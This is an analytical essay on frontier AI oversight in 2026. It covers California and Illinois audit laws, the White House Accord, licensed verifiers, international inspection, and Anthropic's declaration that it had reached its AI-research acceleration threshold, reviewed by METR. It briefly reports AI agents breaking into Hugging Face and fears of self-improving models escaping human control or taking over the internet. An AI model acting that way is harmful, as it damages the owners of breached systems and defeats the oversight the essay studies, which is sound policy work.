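California's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a large company. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same developer up to $600 million. A California penalty would do harm mainly through bad publicity or through what prosecutors uncovered while investigating.

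Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. A developer that releases a model every three months could release four between audits, so an annual audit is better suited to checking how a company makes decisions than a particular model.

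### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*, which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they may charge the companies they assess market rates, but payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an auditor over conflicts of interest, misleading statements or poor cybersecurity.

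AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The state can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

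Gujarat's experience with compulsory audits suggests that it makes sense to regulate the auditors first. But Illinois's audits will begin a year before California's registry has to open, and the same few organisations will probably do the audits in both states. The ban on payment by results also leaves the main conflict of interest in place, because a company can still choose its own auditor.

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and asked a group of experts for further recommendations, which his office released on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state itself should set baseline standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

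Other proposals concern auditors' independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, as Gujarat now does. Auditors would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, so a company could protect a trade secret from competitors without hiding it from the government.

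The report also proposes an emergency power to shut down a model, under conditions described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. "Compelling" and "serious" are imprecise, but a judge could at least ask the state to show its evidence.

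None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit."

### June 2026: restrictions without a published standard

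In spring 2026, federal testing of frontier models depended on voluntary agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After reports in May that the White House might start vetting models before release, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Severe consequences followed in June, though no standard had been published.

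The fullest account is Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former Trump White House adviser on AI. In June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up an officially voluntary, partly classified testing programme. According to the essay, the administration then revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be limited to a small set of American companies at the government's request. This is one person's account, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of OpenAI, one of the companies affected.

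The essay mainly objects that nobody, including the officials who decided, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. It predicts that officials would therefore refuse every request, which is plausible because the public rarely blames them for delay. A published threshold protects officials as well as companies, because an official can point to the test that the model passed.

Delay also costs developers money, because they earn back much of a model's training cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a six-week delay uses up almost a quarter of it. The essay adds that developers learn how to improve their safeguards by seeing how people use a model, and that restricting the best models to a few powerful organisations is itself dangerous.

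The essay nevertheless calls the security concerns legitimate. A government that discovers a serious danger may have to act before it has written a standard, just as regulators sometimes ground an aircraft model before they know why one crashed. It can still give its order an expiry date and state what evidence would be enough to lift it. Parts of a test may have to stay secret so that developers can't train their models on the questions, but the government can still publish the pass mark.

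Both companies have since released newer models to the public. In September, advocacy groups were still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They argued that Congress needed to see the framework to write a law.

### The White House Accord

At the end of September the administration took a much softer approach with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies for four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

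The accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Their knowledge would help in writing a standard, but they also have an interest in choosing one they already satisfy.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the accord does not require them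 to publish anything.

The accord could still make a difference, because a company that hires an auditor has to write down its controls and will find it awkward to dismiss the auditor later. But a company can leave the accord at any time, and the developers that an audit would embarrass are the most likely to leave.

### Prospects for a federal law

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A federal law could set one standard for every American developer and settle how far states may regulate AI. The White House has opposed state regulation of AI since an executive order in December 2025.

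The November elections improved the chances of legislation, but the president can still veto it. The new Congress will have at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

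Wiblin therefore expects more from narrow measures that both parties support, such as better protection against model theft, and from attaching AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass. Narrow rules could give the government information about incidents without giving it a general power to stop a release.

### Licensed private verifiers

Governments struggle to hire enough AI experts and to update their rules quickly. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license private regulators to do much of the regulatory work. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, promotes a similar plan for independent verification organisations. Both Hadfield and Fathom have influenced California policy. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the November report, and the California Senate Rules Committee's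 *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

In Fathom's version, the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses the verifiers. Developers join voluntarily, and certified developers receive some protection from lawsuits. A verifier loses its licence if the companies it certifies don't achieve the required outcomes.

Suppose the government limits how many times AI agents may break into outside computer systems per billion tasks. Elected politicians would set the limit, and verifiers would work out how to test whether agents stay within it. A verifier with a faster or more accurate test should win more clients, so testing would improve without a new law each time. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that separating the politicians' role from the verifiers' would "insulate the facts" from politics.

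Scholl raises the main objection in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, arguing that if developers choose their verifier, verifiers will compete to be quick and cheap and will apply only the minimum rules. Customers may not demand better. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because their own property could burn down, but much of the harm from an AI model may fall on people who never bought it. The threat of punishment may also be weak. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000.

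The government can judge verifiers by outcomes for break-ins, which happen often enough to count, but not for catastrophes. If it wanted each certified developer to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, then by the rule of three, five developers would need 600 years without a catastrophe to show that they met this standard. For the worst risks, the government would have to judge verifiers by their methods, so it would need much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to them.

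Random assignment would stop developers from picking the most lenient verifier, as it did in Gujarat. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That seems too pessimistic, because a state could have a second team repeat some of each verifier's tests, then give more work to the verifiers whose findings held up. Verifiers would then compete for the state's approval on accuracy instead of competing for clients. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that could do this kind of job, accrediting and funding evaluators independently of the companies.

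Under SB 813 as passed, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case. This avoids one danger in Fathom's plan, because a lenient certificate gives a company only limited protection, but it also gives companies less reason to volunteer.

Making audits compulsory would solve that problem, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Both could be right, depending on whether the law specifies a form to complete or a question the auditor has to answer.

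### Should state testing institutes regulate?

Governments could also do more of the testing themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has expertise that few regulators can match. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the government had allocated AISI £400 million until the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to improve existing regulators' AI skills. The paper argued that AISI should have independence guaranteed by law but should not become a regulator.

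Its main reason was trust. Developers cooperate with AISI partly because it cannot punish them, and an engineer may speak more freely to a scientist than to an inspector. AISI could develop tests and share its findings with regulators, which would make the decisions. The institute also thought frontier AI might eventually need a new regulator.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) goes much further, proposing a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes oversees audits of the largest models and can pause development if the risks are unacceptable. The institutes could then act without having to persuade a slower agency. But they would be judging models with tests they had designed themselves, and might be slow to admit that a test was poor.

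A public body can have the power to demand information without being able to punish companies. America's National Transportation Safety Board can compel airlines to hand over evidence after a crash, but it can only make recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An AI testing institute with similar powers would not have to wait for companies to invite it in, and they would have less to fear from it than from a regulator. It could also criticise the regulator, as the Board often criticises the FAA.

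An institute needs legal protection from the government of the day, whatever its powers. The Tony Blair Institute points to Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent and never did. According to Hyperdimensional, US officials dismissed a new head of CAISI within days and reportedly ordered its staff to stop work for much of the period when the government was most worried about frontier models.

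### International inspection

Many proposals for an international AI inspectorate take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They weigh and measure the material, compare it with the country's records, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. Cloth swabs can pick up particles that reveal undeclared enrichment.

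The IAEA also has a quantity to look for, while no comparable figure exists for AI. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the plutonium is in a form a country could quickly use.

| Task | Nuclear inspectors | AI inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Count the key material | Can weigh uranium and plutonium | Can count chips, but not copies of a model |
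| Detect a change of use | Can measure enrichment | Cannot easily tell training from ordinary use |
| Find undeclared work | Can look for traces on surfaces | Have no physical trace of a finished model to look for |
| Know how much is dangerous | Have agreed quantities | Have no agreed measure |

Inspectors have a better chance of monitoring a model's training than of tracking copies of the finished model, because a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive that an employee could carry in a pocket. If inspectors know how many chips a data centre has and how heavily they were used, they can compare the total computation with the developer's records. If the records covered only 60% of it, the developer would have to account for the rest. The IAEA uses similar bookkeeping for plutonium, but software records are easier to fake than physical material.

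Scholefield and colleagues quote a statement by AISI that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which passes a test of dangerous knowledge is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is different from helping a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests starting with a result that would persuade governments to act, such as one from a controlled trial with real novices, and working backwards to a practical test. International inspectors would need evidence of that quality, since a country is unlikely to halt a valuable project because of a disputed test score.

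Nuclear inspection has limits too. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting. The IAEA can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, but it cannot shut down a facility. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response, and two of them, the United States and China, have most of the leading AI developers.

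Governments have so far agreed on much less. In 2026 nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI, according to Finland's foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest companies to follow such guidelines. O'Shaughnessy expects that an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one. A country without a frontier developer can still tell its hospitals and ministries not to buy models that haven't been independently tested.

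## What follows when a threshold is reached: the case of AI that speeds up AI research

In November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had reached the threshold in its own safety framework for AI that speeds up AI research. No regulator had set that threshold, and no law prescribed what the company had to do next. The case also involved independent oversight and a purpose constraint. An outside evaluator had examined the evidence, and within three weeks Anthropic announced a new limit on the purposes for which its researchers may use a new model.

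### Why developers watch for it

Most capability thresholds concern one kind of harm, such as help with a biological weapon. AI that speeds up AI research could bring a developer to all the other thresholds sooner and leave less time to prepare for each. A company that needs six months to test each model and build safeguards for it can keep up if it finishes a new model every six months. If it finishes one every three months, it falls another three months behind with each model.

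In *recursive self-improvement*, AI models help to build better models, which then help to build the next ones. Developers already do some of this, for example when a model writes code that filters training data. In its most extreme form, a model would build its successor without any human involvement. Dario Amodei thinks models may be capable of this in the near future, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do it" (quoted by the forecaster Eli Lifland in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

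In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had been much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. Now he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

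More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

### The definition and its revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has to meet three conditions:

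- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress". It compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more compute normally make training nine times as effective each year. At double the rate, training would become 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year.

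Some developers also set an *early warning level* so that they can prepare before a model reaches the real threshold. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed one for cyberattacks, according to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's policy has no separate early level for AI research, though it suggests that adding one may be sensible. METR nevertheless refers to Anthropic's "early warning threshold", apparently meaning the doubling test.

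Anthropic has changed the threshold several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | First policy, with a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt, but none for AI research |
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development; self-copying now only prompts further evaluation |
| March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
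| February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Revises how it applies the AI research threshold |
| July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing |

An example illustrates the July change. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. Without AI, progress would now have slowed to 5 points a year, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, yet the company is moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because such a trend might stay level. The argument is reasonable, but the change took effect only a week before the cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's August risk report, which concluded that the company had not reached the threshold.

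### What METR found

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was accelerating, along with a review of the August report's section on automated research. From 12 August to 29 October its staff had worked with Anthropic's data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, compute figures and staff surveys, and they conducted about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information it considered too sensitive.

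Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it called this estimate very uncertain.

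Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because a company speeds up less than its employees do, since they may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

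METR's estimate could be too high. It covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that models may have improved less at messier work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. But METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, so the acceleration could continue. METR was not confident about this and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

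It is unclear from these figures whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. The policy requires the new pace to be double both the old pace and the pace Anthropic could expect today without AI. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2. The new pace would then be 1.9 times the old one and about 1.6 times the pace without AI, which falls short of both requirements. If the new pace were 3, METR's upper figure, it would meet both.

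METR's review concluded that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe and that they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold concerns how fast models are improving, while the risk depends on what those particular models could do. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July, but METR's Ajeya Cotra, reading the new assessment in November, thought that it had.

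A definition that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2 requires more precision than anyone has, but it gives the two sides something specific to disagree about.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could and did disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

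Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

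The second reason is a good one, because if a new training method explains part of the acceleration, publishing it would speed up every competitor. But that reason doesn't rule out showing the evidence to a government in confidence, as California's experts have proposed for audit findings. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report.

### Reaching the threshold by expectation

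Anthropic announced its decision in an unusual place, the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. American law penalises companies that mislead investors in a prospectus. Zinner compared successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

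A day earlier, Anthropic had published its conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two positions are consistent because the policy lets Anthropic count what it expects as well as what it observes.

Without that provision, the company would detect an acceleration late. Suppose an index normally rises 14 points a year. If the pace doubles, the index gains only 3.5 extra points in the first three months, and the uncertainty in a single model's score can be that large. By the time the doubling is clear, the company may have trained several more models. The provision's drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. The prospectus did not include the names of the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them.

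Anthropic deserves some credit, because it could have kept arguing that no current model had crossed the threshold, and METR's figures would have given that argument reasonable support.

### What the policy required

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the original idea behind safety frameworks, the *if-then commitment*. If a model reaches a threshold before the matching safeguards are ready, the company delays it. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, worked this way. The policy committed the company to halt development and deployment if a model might cross certain thresholds, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

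The February 2026 rewrite changed the consequences. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the threshold for automated research, its own plans include:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
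- logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats from employees or from models
- systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as intended
- public reports on progress, with outside review

Anthropic had already finished one more item on the list, an automated system for finding ways around its own biological weapons filters. It completed the system on 6 October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

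The recommendations for the industry are stricter. A developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

The policy still requires a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it must wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The policy allows a delay but does not require one in what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies reach the threshold at about the same time and some are careless. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement",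 so Anthropic can hardly be sure that it is alone.

### The delay and the 14-day bar

On 30 November Amodei announced several voluntary steps. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety work fell short. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic was using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that protect model weights from theft. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

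The other step was an experimental rule about purpose. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on the capabilities of future models, though safety work is exempt. The 14-day rule in British embryo research is instead a deadline after which the research must stop.

Anthropic's rule forbids a purpose, so someone has to decide whether a project serves it, which is hard in AI research because the forbidden and permitted purposes overlap. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a better tool for finding errors in training data could serve either aim. Since Anthropic classifies its own projects, a team in a hurry has a reason to describe its work as safety research. The company could limit this by listing the exempt projects before the model is ready and making all others wait.

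According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the bar applies to new models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. An overall index would be a poor test, because a model built for research could look like a minor update even though it is the kind the bar is meant to cover. A separate test of research ability would catch such a model. In the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an internal model called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, about a month's progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

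A waiting period is easy to measure, but it may be hard to decide when one should start. A developer can keep training a model for months and save a new version every few days. If each version counts as a new model, the waiting periods overlap and researchers can never use the newest version. If only the first version counts, they can move on to much better versions without waiting. Anthropic would need to define how much a model must improve before a new waiting period starts.

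METR is best placed to verify compliance because its staff inside Anthropic have nearly as much access as the company's own risk teams. Computer logs can show which model ran which job and when, but they are weaker evidence of what the job was for. An evaluator could also check how much computing power each team uses, much as chemical weapons inspectors check quantities of chemicals. If safety teams normally use a tenth of the company's computing power and their share rises to half whenever a new model is under the restriction, Anthropic should have to explain the increase.

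The training delay is harder to verify from outside. The public never saw the original schedule, so it can't tell whether Anthropic postponed a training run from November or would have started it late anyway. Amodei's September essay calls embedded evaluators the key step in making such commitments verifiable. These evaluators could check the schedule and chip use, but their reports would still be subject to Anthropic's redactions.

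### How much time it buys

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much larger slowdown, estimated the effects with a mathematical model of AI progress. The table gives their median forecasts, which are all very uncertain.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work comes later by |
|---|---|---|
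| 14-day bar, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day bar, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

They expect the six-week pretraining delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates this postponement. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use what researchers learn in the meantime. The bar has a larger effect, even with a much shorter wait, because it slows the research itself.

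Amodei calls the six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could set Anthropic back considerably while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. Fixing 18,000 security problems may also be worth the wait, even if dangerous AI arrives no later. But for anyone who wants more time to study dangerous models, a longer bar would be better than another pretraining delay.

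The length of the bar matters because models now follow each other quickly. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. If it finishes one every six weeks and each advances the frontier, the 14-day bar would keep the newest model out of capabilities research a third of the time. A 60-day bar would always leave researchers at least one model behind, and a 90-day bar at least two.

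### A legal waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that this is far longer than the wait Anthropic chose for itself. The difference can be defended, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would make them all wait. Still, Anthropic could have promised a longer wait that would take effect once its main competitors made the same promise.

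The waiting period is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The others are risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a broader power to pace the frontier. Amodei would let the government use a defined procedure to block models inside a company as well as public releases.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei gives no thought to controlling the officials who would hold this power. He also expects large companies to shape the rules and keep smaller ones out. A fixed waiting period gives officials less power to misuse than most regulation does, because they don't have to judge each model before the period begins. The power to extend it is more worrying, but Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons and allow an appeal. Limiting the rule to the most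 capable models would spare most small companies, though the wait would hurt a small company that reached the frontier more than it would hurt Google.

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about China. A law would bind American companies, which Amodei estimates are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead, so the United States would need an international agreement. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable and that careful choices can make the risks very small, so someone who shares his view can use the lead to work on safety.

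### Automatic or discretionary consequences

Anthropic decided that it had reached its threshold, and then decided how to respond. The threshold did not automatically stop anything, and the company would probably not have broken its policy if it had continued pretraining in November.

An automatic consequence keeps a company from making excuses when it has the most to lose by stopping. It also requires a reliable definition of the threshold, and Anthropic admits that this one "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a ratio of 2 had triggered a six-month halt, the company would have had a strong reason to report 1.97, and METR's confidence interval could not have ruled out that figure.

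The automatic response can be milder when the measurement is less reliable. If it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed, the response might be only a public notice, an outside review and a short waiting period, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. A longer halt would need a decision by someone who has seen all the evidence. Amodei's legal proposal has roughly this structure, with a fixed minimum wait that an agency can extend.

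### Who may move the line

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect and record what has changed. These rules make changes visible, but the board members who vote on them all belong to the company that the threshold is supposed to restrain.

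Changes to safety commitments were harder to see in the past. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model at the third. It had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the main version history did not mention dropping the promise, though a marked-up document linked from the page did. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. The current policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests the company had also promised.

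Companies need some freedom to relax their limits because otherwise they would set only weak ones, as Mowshowitz points out. He expects developers to alter a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and to act as if they had crossed it when a model is obviously dangerous. He wants them to honour thresholds even when the result seems silly, because a commitment is of little use if it holds only while the company agrees with it. He also argues that people had relied on the promises Anthropic dropped in February, and that breaking them makes later agreements between developers harder.

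OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed an "evolving limit". The rule for moving such a limit matters as much as its starting point. Newman and colleagues argue that government, academia and civil society should help set and oversee thresholds. Anthropic likewise prefers, in its policy, that outside bodies decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough.

Until such a body exists, a company can make its thresholds harder to change when doing so would be convenient. It could apply stricter wording at once but looser wording only to models it has not begun to train. It could also publish its results under both the old and new definitions for the first year. If Anthropic had done this in July, readers of the August report could have seen whether the new wording changed the conclusion.
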